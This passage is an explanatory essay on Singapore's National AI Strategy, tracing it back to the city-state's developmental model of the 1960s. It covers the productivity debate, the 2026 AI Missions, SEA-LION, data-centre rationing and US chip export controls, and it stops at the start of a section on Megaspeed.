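# Singapore's National AI Strategy and the developmental city-state model

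## What is a developmental city-state, and how did Singapore become one?

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. It was a British colony and trading port until self-government in 1959, joined Malaysia in 1963 and became independent in 1965. In 2019 its government published a National AI Strategy, a plan for which industries should use artificial intelligence, what skills and research the state will pay for, and how public agencies will work with companies. A second version followed in December 2023 and an update on 20 May 2026. The country has a small home market and cannot make the most advanced AI chips, so the plan relies on foreign technology firms, public money and a few powerful agencies. Singapore's government has worked this way since the 1960s, when it wanted textile mills and transistor plants. Political scientists call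 such governments developmental states.

### An idea from Japan, on one island

A developmental state makes economic growth its main aim and steers firms, finance and labour towards chosen industries. The term goes back to *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), in which the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson studied Japan's industrial policy from 1925 to 1975. Johnson saw the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) as central to that policy. Private companies owned Japan's factories, but MITI, working with the Ministry of Finance, could limit how they competed and help to finance them. Johnson contrasted Japan, whose officials pursued particular economic outcomes, with a regulatory state such as the United States, which sets the rules of competition and leaves the outcome to the market.

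The sociologist Manuel Castells applied the idea of the developmental state to Singapore in *The Developmental City State in an Open World Economy* (1988). A developmental city-state has the same aim as a developmental state such as Japan, but its government runs a single city and relies on foreign firms and open trade, whereas Japan had large companies of its own and a protected home market. The economic historian W. G. Huff's *What Is the Singapore Model of Economic Development?* (1995) described extensive planning without a rigid central plan, and gave services as much weight as manufactured exports.

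Singapore turned to foreign firms because it lacked the home market and the industrialists to build an export industry itself. Japanese and Korean manufacturers could sell at home, protected by tariffs, while they learned to compete abroad. Singapore tried this on a small scale, putting up trade barriers under its 1961 to 1964 development plan. Textiles and clothing grew a little, but separation from Malaysia in 1965 left a market of under two million people. The economist Alwyn Young's *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992) compares Singapore with Hong Kong, another British port, where refugees from Shanghai had brought capital, foremen and machinery orders. In 1966, 55% of Singapore's workers had no schooling, against 19% of Hong Kong's. Multinational companies could supply the technology and managers Singapore lacked, and they already had customers. Athukorala and Ekanayake (2024) call Singapore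 the first country to base its export industry on such firms.

### Building the machine

In October 1960 a United Nations mission under the Dutch economist Albert Winsemius arrived to advise on industry. Unemployment was high and the port's trade had stopped growing. The mission recommended a single agency to promote industry, and in August 1961 the government founded the Economic Development Board (EDB) with a budget of S$100 million. The board could lend to firms, buy shares in them, lay out industrial land and post officers abroad. It also had close ties to senior government leaders, and its first chairman, Hon Sui Sen, became finance minister in 1970. Winsemius stayed on as an adviser until 1984.

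The early results were poor. The government drained and levelled swampland at Jurong, in the west of the island, for a giant industrial estate, but in 1967 only about 12,000 people worked on its 17,000 acres. In July of that year Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces, whose bases directly and indirectly supported about 16% of the workforce. Young finds the speeches of the time desperate.

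Tax relief was one of the government's tools. Since 1959 it had offered "pioneer" firms an exemption from the 40% profits tax for five years or more, selecting them by the size of their investment and the type of technology. In 1967 it added a 90% exemption on export profits from large investments. Local firms could apply, but nearly all the beneficiaries were foreign, because few local firms could make a sizeable investment in an advanced new industry.

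Changes to labour law in 1968 gave management sole control over promotion, transfer, recruitment and dismissal, which unions could no longer bargain over, and disputes went to compulsory arbitration. Singapore lost about 40,000 working days a year to strikes in the mid-1960s, but between 1978 and 1990 it lost days to strikes in only two years. From 1972 a National Wages Council of government, employers and unions issued yearly guidelines on pay. In the 1970s the EDB set up joint training centres with companies such as Philips and the German camera maker Rollei, so that school leavers learned on the machines investors would use.

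The Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme that dates from 1955, gave the government some control over both wages and capital. Employer and employee each paid in 5% of salary at first, 15% by 1975 and 25% by 1984. In 1986 the government lowered the employer's rate to 10% to cut labour costs. In 1980 the fund held 95% of its money in government securities, so a worker's pension contribution was in effect a loan to the state for roads, flats and factories.

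The semiconductor business offers the clearest example of how all this looked to an investor. American chip makers were then looking for cheap places to assemble their products. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, recalls in his memoirs that Texas Instruments chose Singapore in 1968 and began production within 50 days of its decision. National Semiconductor followed. When Hewlett-Packard sent a scout, an EDB officer kept giving him information until he agreed to visit. The company then rented the top floors of a six-storey building. When the lift's power supply was not ready in time for a visit by William Hewlett, one of the company's founders, the EDB ran a cable over from the building next door. Lee tells the story with some relish and from the winning side, but it does show that the EDB was offering investors a government that would deal with a foreign manager's problems the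 same week.

Foreign investment in manufacturing averaged under S$30 million a year in the first half of the 1960s, then reached S$151 million in 1968 and S$708 million in 1972. Electronics employed about 12,000 people in 1971 and 72,000 in 1980, and by 1983 Singapore exported more disk drives than any other country. Young points out that the pioneer tax break had existed since 1959 but drew few investors until the state began to put in large sums of its own. The Development Bank of Singapore, which took over the EDB's industrial lending in 1968, raised its loans and shareholdings from S$45 million to S$340 million in two and a half years. The new labour law and the chip makers' search for sites came in the same year, so the timing doesn't show which of them mattered most.

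By the early 1970s the government held shares in dozens of companies, and in 1974 it founded Temasek to own them on a commercial basis, separately from the ministries that made policy. Temasek's first portfolio of 35 companies, worth S$354 million, included Singapore Airlines, shipyards, the development bank and a bird park. Its sole shareholder is the Minister for Finance, as a corporate body. Temasek's board and managers choose the investments, and the government says it takes no part, though board appointments need the consent of Singapore's president. Temasek still has close ties to the government. Its chairman, Teo Chee Hean, is a former deputy prime minister, and Ho Ching, chief executive until 2021, is married to Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister for nearly all of her tenure. Temasek (2026) valued its portfolio at S$518 billion on 31 March 2026, with 43% of it in companies based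 in Singapore. The rest includes stakes in foreign AI developers.

Four features of this system can be compared with Singapore's AI policy. A lead agency close to the political leadership picks industries and courts investors. Foreign firms are the main source of growth. The state owns much of the capital. The state also controls land, skills and savings, so it can prepare a site, a workforce and finance for an industry that does not yet exist.

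### Did the economy become more productive?

Output per person grew by 6.6% a year between 1966 and 1990, which doubles incomes in about a decade. Whether that speaks for the model depends on where the growth came from. An economy can produce more because it uses more machines and more workers, or because it gets more out of each. Growth accounting separates the two. The part that added inputs cannot explain is growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

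TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, worked this out for Singapore and its three fast-growing neighbours. He counted an educated worker as more labour than an uneducated one. Singapore's output grew by 8.5% a year, its capital by 11.5% and its labour by 5.7%, and labour received 47% of income. So:

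8.5 − (0.53 × 11.5) − (0.47 × 5.7) = 8.5 − 6.1 − 2.7 = −0.3% a year

| Young's estimates, % a year | Output | Capital | Labour | Labour's share of income | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 (without farming) | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 (without farming) | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

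Singapore's efficiency, then, did not improve at all over a quarter-century of very fast growth. (Young's 1995 version puts the figure at plus 0.2%, which changes little.) His earlier paper attributes this to industrial targeting. Factory workers get better at making a product with practice, but Singapore's planners kept moving the economy on to harder products before workers had become efficient at making the existing ones.

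Paul Krugman brought this result to a wide public in 1994 with *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*. He wrote that Singapore had grown by "perspiration rather than inspiration" and compared it with Stalin's Soviet Union. The employed share of the population had risen from 27% to 51%, and investment from 11% of output to more than 40%. Neither increase can be repeated, and growth of this sort must slow down because each extra machine adds less than the one before. He also noted that most of the investment came from domestic savings, despite the prominence of foreign companies.

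Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, came at the question from the other side. All output ends up as somebody's income, so if an economy gets more out of its inputs, then wages or the return on capital must rise. One can therefore measure TFP from prices:

TFP growth = (capital's share × growth in the return on capital) + (labour's share × growth in wages)

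With consistent data the two methods must agree. In Young's figures, capital grows 3 points a year faster than output while its share of income stays about the same, which implies that the return on each unit of capital fell by 3% a year, or by half over the period. Wages for labour of a given quality rose by 2.8% a year. Productivity growth is therefore (0.53 × −3.0) + (0.47 × 2.8), or −0.3% a year again. But Hsieh looked at evidence on the return itself and found that it had not fallen. Replacing −3.0 with zero gives +1.3%. Hsieh's own estimates, which also use other data, average 1.8% a year for roughly 1970 to 1990, against −0.5% on Young's method. If he is right, Singapore's official accounts overstate how much capital the country built up, and a fair amount of its growth came from higher productivity.

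Young (1998), in *Alternative estimates of productivity growth in the NIC's*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He found computational and methodological errors, and correcting them brought the results from Hsieh's own data close to the standard ones. Fernald and Neiman (2011) later explained why the two economists' estimates differed. They split the economy into firms with tax breaks and cheap capital, many of them foreign, and firms without. They argue that Hsieh's steady return on capital describes only the firms without these advantages, so it misses the growing subsidies to the rest. A fall in monopoly profits accounts for more of the gap. Their overall estimate of productivity growth is slightly negative, close to Young's. Output grew by nearly 10% a year among the favoured firms even as their technology declined, and by about 6% among the others, whose technology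 improved.

That last result suggests that the policies the EDB used to bring in multinationals did not raise the level of technology. It rests on incomplete data, as its authors say, and the dispute is not fully settled. *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a paper on the trade ministry's website, applied Hsieh's method to 1997–2009 and again got the higher number. Still, the balance of evidence favours Young. Singaporeans did become rich, and their city attracted investors, put nearly everyone to work and sent their children to secondary school, which most countries that were poor in 1965 did not manage. But the figures undermine the claim that the state's choice of industries made the economy unusually efficient.

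### The political price

The other objection is to how the government obtained those savings and that industrial peace. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959. In February 1963 the security forces detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists without trial, and from 1968 to 1981 the party held every seat in parliament. The main union federation is its ally. Critics say that a workforce with free unions and a real opposition would not have accepted the 1968 labour law, or combined employer and employee pension contributions that reached half of salary. In Young's table, labour's share of income is far lower in Singapore than in the other three economies. This is consistent with the criticism, although an economy with many refineries and other machinery-heavy plants would have a low share in any case.

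The government defends its approach by saying it had no room for error. The 1950s had brought riots, strikes and stagnation, the British were leaving, and investors could go elsewhere. On this view, workers gave up bargaining power in return for jobs, schools and homes. The public housing board did house more than 70% of the population by the early 1980s. Admirers abroad go further and take Asia's success as proof that economies do better with fewer civil liberties and more planning. Krugman replies that a superior system should show exceptional gains in efficiency, and he finds none.

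Hong Kong complicates the argument for both sides. Between 1960 and 1985 its income per head grew as fast as Singapore's, at about 6% a year, under a government that mostly left business alone and invested about half as much of its output as Singapore did at its peak. But Hong Kong started with better-educated workers and industrialists from Shanghai, and its colonial rulers did not face elections either. The defence of Singapore's controls is strongest for the emergency of 1967 and 1968, when a strike-prone port might well have lost Texas Instruments to a rival. It is much weaker for the two decades of full employment and rising incomes that followed.

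## How does the state promote AI, and what has it achieved?

In May 2017 the National Research Foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office, committed S$150 million over five years to AI Singapore (AISG), a new programme based at the National University of Singapore. In its best-known scheme, 100 Experiments, a company brought a problem that no product on the market could solve, and AISG assigned a small team of researchers and engineers to it for some months. AISG paid up to S$250,000 and the company matched it. Companies chose the problems under this scheme, but that choice has since passed to the ministries and then, in 2026, to a council chaired by the prime minister.

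### From experiments to whole sectors

The first National AI Strategy (NAIS 1), released in November 2019, named five national projects: planning freight movements, handling residents' complaints about their estates, predicting and managing chronic disease, adapting school lessons to each pupil, and clearing travellers at the border. Four of the five were public services, where the government already held the data and could be the first customer.

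NAIS 2.0 followed in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. It described its change of approach as a move from projects to systems. A freight-planning system and a hospital algorithm draw on the same engineers, chips and data rules, so the government turned to supplying those. The document set out 15 actions under ten "enablers", including talent, research, data and compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on). This was a more sensible plan than a list of five applications, but a better supply of engineers and data doesn't oblige a bank or a factory to use them.

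The February 2026 budget introduced national AI Missions in four sectors that together produce about 40% of GDP: advanced manufacturing, finance, connectivity (ports, airports and transport) and healthcare. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) counts nine Missions across these sectors. The government also promised to review regulations and to align research, regulation and investment promotion with the Missions, according to finews.asia's *Singapore Bets Big on AI in 2026 Budget*. The new National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong is responsible for this work.

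The Singapore government explains its focus on whole sectors in the 2026 Update, published on 20 May. It concedes that most businesses using AI are still experimenting and that few have seen returns across the whole company, and it fears that a small group of firms and workers will get far ahead of the rest. It also wants problems "sharp enough to attract world-leading AI companies", which is as much an argument about promoting investment as a technical one. The government has a growth target in mind too. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament in 2026 that AI was critical to keeping growth at 2% to 3% a year over the next decade, according to TechNode Global.

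The Update keeps the ten enablers and revises the priority under each. It includes a Champions of AI programme for leading companies, an idea that the government's Economic Strategy Review of June 2026 also took up. The National AI Impact Programme is meant to help 10,000 small firms over three years move from trying AI to relying on it in their operations.

The government has made two separate commitments of more than S$1 billion each to AI. In the February 2024 budget Wong, then finance minister, promised the first, over five years, for compute, talent and industry development. In January 2026 the government committed the second to public AI research and research talent for 2025 to 2030, a figure that MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) repeats. Each comes to roughly S$200 million a year, or about 0.03% of GDP. That is too little for the state to build an AI industry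 by itself, and the money is mostly meant to encourage others to invest.

### Inside a Mission

Gan announced the three finance Missions on 18 November 2026. As trade minister, he oversees the EDB, which works to attract investors, and he also chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator.

The first Mission is about scams. A victim's money can pass through several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. Chiang (2026) writes in *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* that five banks are already pooling transaction data so that AI models can look for patterns across all of them. In early 2027, MAS will begin a design study on who should govern and operate a permanent version of this arrangement.

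The second concerns loans to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Lenders know little about these firms, so borrowing is slow and expensive. MAS will invite AI companies to build credit tools and test them on synthetic data, which imitates real records without exposing any customer's information. It will decide what data and infrastructure a larger system needs only after the trials.

The third Mission would let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, make payments. An agent would act within set limits on its authority and spending, and the firm using it would stay accountable for what it does. One idea being tested is to write conditions into the transaction, so that the money moves only when they are met.

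A new body, the Future of Finance Institute, will supply developers with synthetic data, starting with financial crime, and run an "Agentic Money Sandbox" in which banks can try out agents with digital money, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). CNA's *MAS commits S$220 million to accelerate innovation in the fintech sector* (2026) describes a grant scheme with a track for AI adoption.

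The case for state involvement is strongest for the scam Mission, because no bank could assemble that data alone and rival banks have little reason to share it. A regulator that deals with a handful of large banks can bring them together. The lending Mission is less obviously a job for the state, since banks already profit from judging borrowers well. All three Missions are still trials, and Gan has promised to take those that work "towards wider deployment".

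### Laboratories, company centres and shareholdings

In 1968 the EDB offered American chip makers cheap labour and quick service. AI companies want other things, so the government's pitch now includes long-term health records from an integrated public hospital system, a busy port and airport to test on, trained graduates, and public agencies that will buy the product. Technology companies deal mainly with Digital Industry Singapore, a joint office of the EDB and two other agencies. The EDB also still runs a pioneer tax incentive descended from the 1959 scheme.

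More than 70 companies have opened what the Singapore government calls AI Centres of Excellence, teams that build AI products or help others to use them. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia have laboratories in the city, and younger firms such as Cognition, which makes a coding agent, have set up bases. Microsoft's researchers work with a public hospital group to identify people at risk of colorectal cancer, and they mentor doctoral students from two local universities. Philips and Rollei did something similar with the EDB's training centres in the 1970s. A Singaporean, Yi Tay, leads one of the DeepMind teams working on Gemini, Google's main model.

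The figure of 70 covers centres that do very different things. Sea, a Singapore internet group, trains its own models for its shopping platform. Manulife's centre improves the insurer's customer service, and Oracle's lets clients experiment on Oracle's cloud. All of this work is useful, but only some of it is research, and the count doesn't show how many people work in the centres or whether the companies would have hired them anyway.

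Sector centres have produced more shared tools. A manufacturing centre that opened in September 2024 has supported nearly 30 firms and built a common model that predicts when rotating machinery will fail. Sunningdale, a precision plastics maker, developed an inspection system there and expects it to save over S$150,000 a year per product.

The state also owns stakes in the AI industry abroad through two investors, Temasek and GIC. Temasek owns its portfolio, whereas GIC, founded in 1981, manages foreign reserves that belong to the government. Both have invested in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. GIC co-led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Temasek took part. In 2025 Temasek also joined a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX that buys and builds data centres. The government may spend up to half of the long-term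 returns it expects from its investments, so the treasury shares in the gains if these firms prosper, although the stakes bring no laboratory to Singapore.

### SEA-LION

Singapore builds some models itself. Southeast Asians speak more than a thousand languages, but the leading language models learned mostly from English and a few other widely used ones, so they can mishandle local idiom and context. In December 2023 the government started a S$70 million programme to address this. As part of it, AISG builds SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages. The research agency A*STAR builds a companion, MERaLiON, for speech and local accents.

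AISG trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, and they were small, with three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It later switched to building on models whose developers have published the parameters, which anyone may download and train further. AISG trains these models on Southeast Asian text, then tunes them to follow instructions in the region's languages. It has done this with Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, since late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. This gives a small team a far stronger model than it could afford to train from scratch, and lets it switch to another developer's model when a better one appears.

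The extra training added little in some languages. AISG's August 2025 model, an adapted Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, ranked first among open models of under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test suite that AISG maintains to cover language skills, local culture and safety. But in Filipino, Malay and Tamil it scored less than one point out of 100 above the original Gemma 3, because Google had itself made Gemma much better at these languages. AISG and Google Research have worked together on data for training and testing models in the region's languages, so some of AISG's effort may already be inside the base model. That would benefit Southeast Asian users but leave SEA-LION with less to add.

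The Singapore government counts over 60 deployments of SEA-LION in healthcare, education, finance and public services. The best known is in Indonesia, where the technology group GoTo built its Sahabat-AI model on SEA-LION and uses it in the Gojek ride-hailing app. Singapore also publishes the training data, which any developer can use with other base models, so the data may well remain useful after the current models are replaced.

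### Specialists first, then everyone else

AISG struggled to hire Singaporean engineers for its 100 Experiments, so in 2018 it began to train them. Its AI Apprenticeship Programme took people who could already program, gave them about two months of coursework and put them on a company's project for seven months, with a monthly stipend. Twenty batches have now graduated, and a newer version trains people inside company centres.

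NAIS 2.0 set a national target of 15,000 AI practitioners within five years, up from about 4,500. Practitioners here are people with technical skills such as data science or machine learning. In the 2026 Update, the Singapore government reports "good momentum" towards the target but gives no current number. The nearest official figure covers all technology professionals. Young Zhan Heng (2026) reported in *Singapore's digital economy employs 222,000 and accounts for 20% of GDP* that Singapore had 222,200 of them in 2025, and that AI jobs were among the fastest-growing technology jobs. That total also includes cybersecurity, data and other specialists, so it cannot be used as a count of AI practitioners.

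In May 2026, nine foreign researchers were working with local academics under a visiting professorship scheme. One of them, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich, is helping a hospital group use 3D simulation to predict hip fractures.

The larger change in 2026 is for workers who don't build AI models. The government wants 100,000 of them, starting with accountants and lawyers, to become "AI bilingual" over three years, meaning they know their own profession well and can also rework its tasks with AI. It also aims to retrain 40,000 technology workers to direct AI agents instead of writing code. This approach is reasonable because, as AI tools get easier to use, the scarce skill is knowing which parts of a job, such as an audit, to hand over to them.

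The target of 100,000 people is harder to judge. That is about one worker in forty, and most Singaporean workers say they already use AI on the job. The standard will determine whether "bilingual" means more than that. A scheme that counts finished courses could meet its target without changing how anyone audits.

The union federation is involved in this, as it was in the 1970s. It runs more than 3,800 committees, supported by S$300 million in grants, in which employers and workers plan training and new processes. It is now steering these committees towards AI.

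### More firms use AI, but are they more productive?

Singapore has good statistics on the use of AI, and they show very fast growth. The figures up to 2024 come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026) gives the agency's latest figures.

| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
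| Larger firms | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

Among workers surveyed in 2026, 85.7% used AI tools at work, and nearly three-quarters named productivity as a benefit, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore's digital economy grows by $7.6b in 2025* (2026).

It is much less clear whether the strategy caused the rise. IMDA attributed the 2024 jump among small firms mainly to off-the-shelf generative AI tools. A shopkeeper who pays for a chatbot counts as an adopter, and chatbots also spread quickly in countries with no Missions. Subsidies for digital tools probably helped, but the data in the table are not enough to separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

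Firms that have adopted AI do not necessarily use it much. A survey by the Ministry of Manpower (MOM) found that only a small proportion of firms had built AI into their core processes. Sopri (2026) reports in *Adoption is not capability* that in 60% of firms, AI work would stall or stop if one particular person left. In a Straits Times opinion piece, *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026), Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee criticise how the government measures success. They argue that pilot projects show effort but not whether AI is creating economic value. They want grants to lead to measurable adoption and Missions to end in working systems.

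Much of the government's 2026 Update consists of counts, such as 70 centres, 165 start-ups in accelerator programmes and 31,000 bots made by civil servants. These are weaker evidence of achievement than some results from inside the government. The planning authority halved the time it takes to draft tender conditions for state land, and the company registry more than doubled the number of financial statements it can check. Those are gains in output per official, but the tasks are narrow and the agencies reported the results themselves.

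The trade ministry (MTI) told parliament in its *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* that about three in ten firms had adopted AI and that seven in ten of those reported more productive workers. The ministry said more of them were redesigning jobs and creating new ones than cutting staff. It also published an August 2026 statistical study by Sarah Liu, an economist at IMDA. One year after firms adopted AI, their revenue was 16% higher and their employment 8% higher, according to NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026). Liu found no gain yet in productivity or profit.

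Managers say that their workers have become more productive, but the measured results do not show it. These could both be true. If revenue rises by 16% and staff by 8%, revenue per worker rises by about 7%. But productivity usually means value added per worker, which excludes what a firm buys from others, including AI subscriptions and consultants. If those bills rise enough, revenue per worker can grow while value added per worker does not. Managers may also be overrating a tool they chose.

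Even the link between AI and revenue may partly reflect which firms adopt AI. The Economic Survey of Singapore (2026), where the study appeared, notes that AI use tends to build on earlier investment in digital technology. Firms that invest early are often growing anyway.

The government's best defence is that MTI's *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* came too early. It covers AI use only up to 2024, before agents were widely used and before any Mission existed. Firms often need years to reorganise around a new technology, and the costs come before the benefits. So far, though, the pattern is more sales and more workers with no measured gain in efficiency, which is uncomfortably like what Alwyn Young found in Singapore's industrial decades.

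## Where does Singapore get its computing power, and who controls the supply?

The AI Missions and the SEA-LION models run on chips that Singapore has to import. Singapore makes about one in ten of the world's chips, but these are mostly older designs for cars, phones and appliances. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train large AI models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American export law applies to these processors worldwide because they depend on American technology. The government solved earlier shortages by draining Jurong for factory land and having the EDB train technicians, but neither method can produce Nvidia's processors.

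Electricity is the other difficulty. Singapore burns imported natural gas for about 95% of its power, has little room for solar panels, and has promised net-zero emissions by 2050. Its climate also makes servers expensive to cool. But the government does control who gets land and power, and since 2019 it has used that control to ration data centres.

### Rationing by the megawatt

In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres. Singapore's data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity by 2020. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 and has since made companies compete for capacity. In a "call for applications", the EDB and IMDA offer a limited number of megawatts and choose the operators whose plans they expect to benefit Singapore most.

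The first call ended in July 2023 with about 80 megawatts awarded to four bidders: Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of Australia's AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Bidders had to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment, so at 1.3, cooling and other overheads use 30 watts for every 100 watts of computing.

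In May 2024 the Green Data Centre Roadmap promised at least 300 megawatts more data centre capacity in the near term, with extra for operators that use green energy. It also set a goal of bringing every data centre to a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower within ten years. In August 2026 the government awarded 200 megawatts to four operators. Its criteria for the second call were strategic, economic, technical and sustainability outcomes, which leave officials plenty of discretion. Officials have even more discretion under a separate scheme for companies with a "uniquely differentiated value proposition".

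Singapore now has more than 1.6 gigawatts of capacity across about 70 data centres, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). That total includes the capacity awarded in August, which is very unlikely to be running yet, so working capacity is probably nearer 1.4 gigawatts. At full use, 1.6 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Singapore's average electricity demand. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners planned about 1.2 gigawatts for a single campus in Abilene, Texas.

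The government could pick operators carefully, but it had less power to hold them to their plans. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 partly to change that. Data centres with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment will need a licence and must meet energy-efficiency standards. Those with at least 10 megawatts, and cloud companies earning S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, must also plan for disasters and report serious disruptions to IMDA. IMDA can fine firms up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover. It can also enforce an operator's bid commitments, including those on green energy, as licence conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

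IMDA has yet to settle the efficiency standards and other details. All MPs supported the bill, but some asked whether it would drive investment to rival countries. Victor Lye asked whether Singapore can measure the value it gets from each megawatt (CNA, *Victor Lye on Digital Infrastructure Bill*, 2026). The system awards capacity based on promised benefits, so if the government doesn't compare those promises with results, it will have little idea whether it chose the right operators.

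Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which has cheaper land and more power. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and several hundred by the end of 2024. Companies can keep their engineers and customers in Singapore and put the servers an hour's drive away. This suits jobs that can tolerate a short delay, such as training a model. But Singapore can't license a data centre in Johor, and it depends on Malaysia to supply power and approve new sites.

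### Public machines, subsidised cloud and private investment

Researchers in Singapore can use state-owned supercomputers. The National Supercomputing Centre's ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 Nvidia H100 chips. A*STAR used the centre's machines for its MERaLiON speech model, a hospital group used them for a tool that codes medical documents, and climate scientists run detailed forecasts on them. Deployment of a successor, ASPIRE 2B, is due to begin in 2026. The government plans to connect these machines to commercial clouds and partner centres abroad, so researchers can use outside capacity when the local machines are full.

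The American company xAI opened its Colossus training cluster in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 310 times as many as ASPIRE 2A+ has, and doubled the number of chips within months. Newer clusters are larger. ASPIRE 2A+ is large enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, which is most of what Singapore's public laboratories do, but not to train a model that could rival Gemini or Claude.

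Companies get help through the Enterprise Compute Initiative, a S$150 million programme from the 2025 budget that gives them cloud credits, AI tools and consultants. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026. The state's partners are Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The programme is a quick way to get a small manufacturer onto good hardware, but it also means the state is paying for local companies to build their products on American platforms, and moving a finished product to another cloud can be expensive.

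Foreign cloud companies provide most of the capital for computing power in Singapore, as foreign companies did for disk drives forty years ago. AWS's investment in Singapore is set to reach S$23.5 billion by 2028, including about S$11.5 billion invested by 2023, and Microsoft is set to invest S$7 billion by 2029. Both totals cover more than AI chips, but together they are about 200 times the budget of the Enterprise Compute Initiative.

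### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the United States announced new controls on these chips, effective three days later. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two separate requirements that affect Singapore.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs an American licence. The bureau's reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to them may end up with Chinese companies that cannot lawfully buy them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the seller meets reporting requirements. AWS can therefore install new Nvidia chips in a Singapore data centre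 without a licence, while a Singaporean company would need one.

The other requirement applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. A Chinese company doesn't have to smuggle a processor home if it can rent one over the internet from a data centre in Johor. The rule therefore requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a given chip:

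TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100s, or about 5 million TPP, so the United States would not call it significant even if a Chinese company rented the whole machine.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that a user sees. ByteDance, one of the winners of Singapore's first call, could still rent large amounts of compute to rank TikTok videos, but the data centre's suppliers would need a licence if ByteDance used the same amount to train a language model. The United States can therefore restrict how a Chinese company uses American chips in Singapore, even if Singapore has awarded that company electricity.

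### Billed in Singapore, used elsewhere

Nvidia has reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its global chip revenue, but statistics from 2025 show that only 1% of the chips are used there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Three distinctions help explain why this gap need not be suspicious.

Nvidia's 22% figure counts sales billed to Singapore. Many multinationals run their Asian purchasing from Singapore, so Nvidia sends the invoice there even when the servers are for a data centre in another country. The chips may pass through Singapore's port or go straight from a factory in Taiwan to the buyer's data centre. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The 1% figure counts only the chips that are delivered to Singapore and used there.

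A minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's total revenue. Of every US$22 billed to Singapore, about US$1 worth of chips stays and the rest, roughly 95%, goes elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue was US$130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, and 1% of that is US$1.3 billion (about S$1.7 billion), several times what the state spends on AI in a year.

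The figures contradict the crude charge that Singapore imported a fifth of Nvidia's output and lost track of it, but they don't show where the other 95% went. Most of it may well be in American companies' data centres, but a smuggler could also use a Singapore invoice. A chip's location doesn't reveal its user either, since somebody in Beijing can rent a server in Johor. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect goods that never enter the country, so they have to rely on what companies declare.

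### Megaspeed and "trusted access"

Much of this concern comes from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It allegedly passed chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

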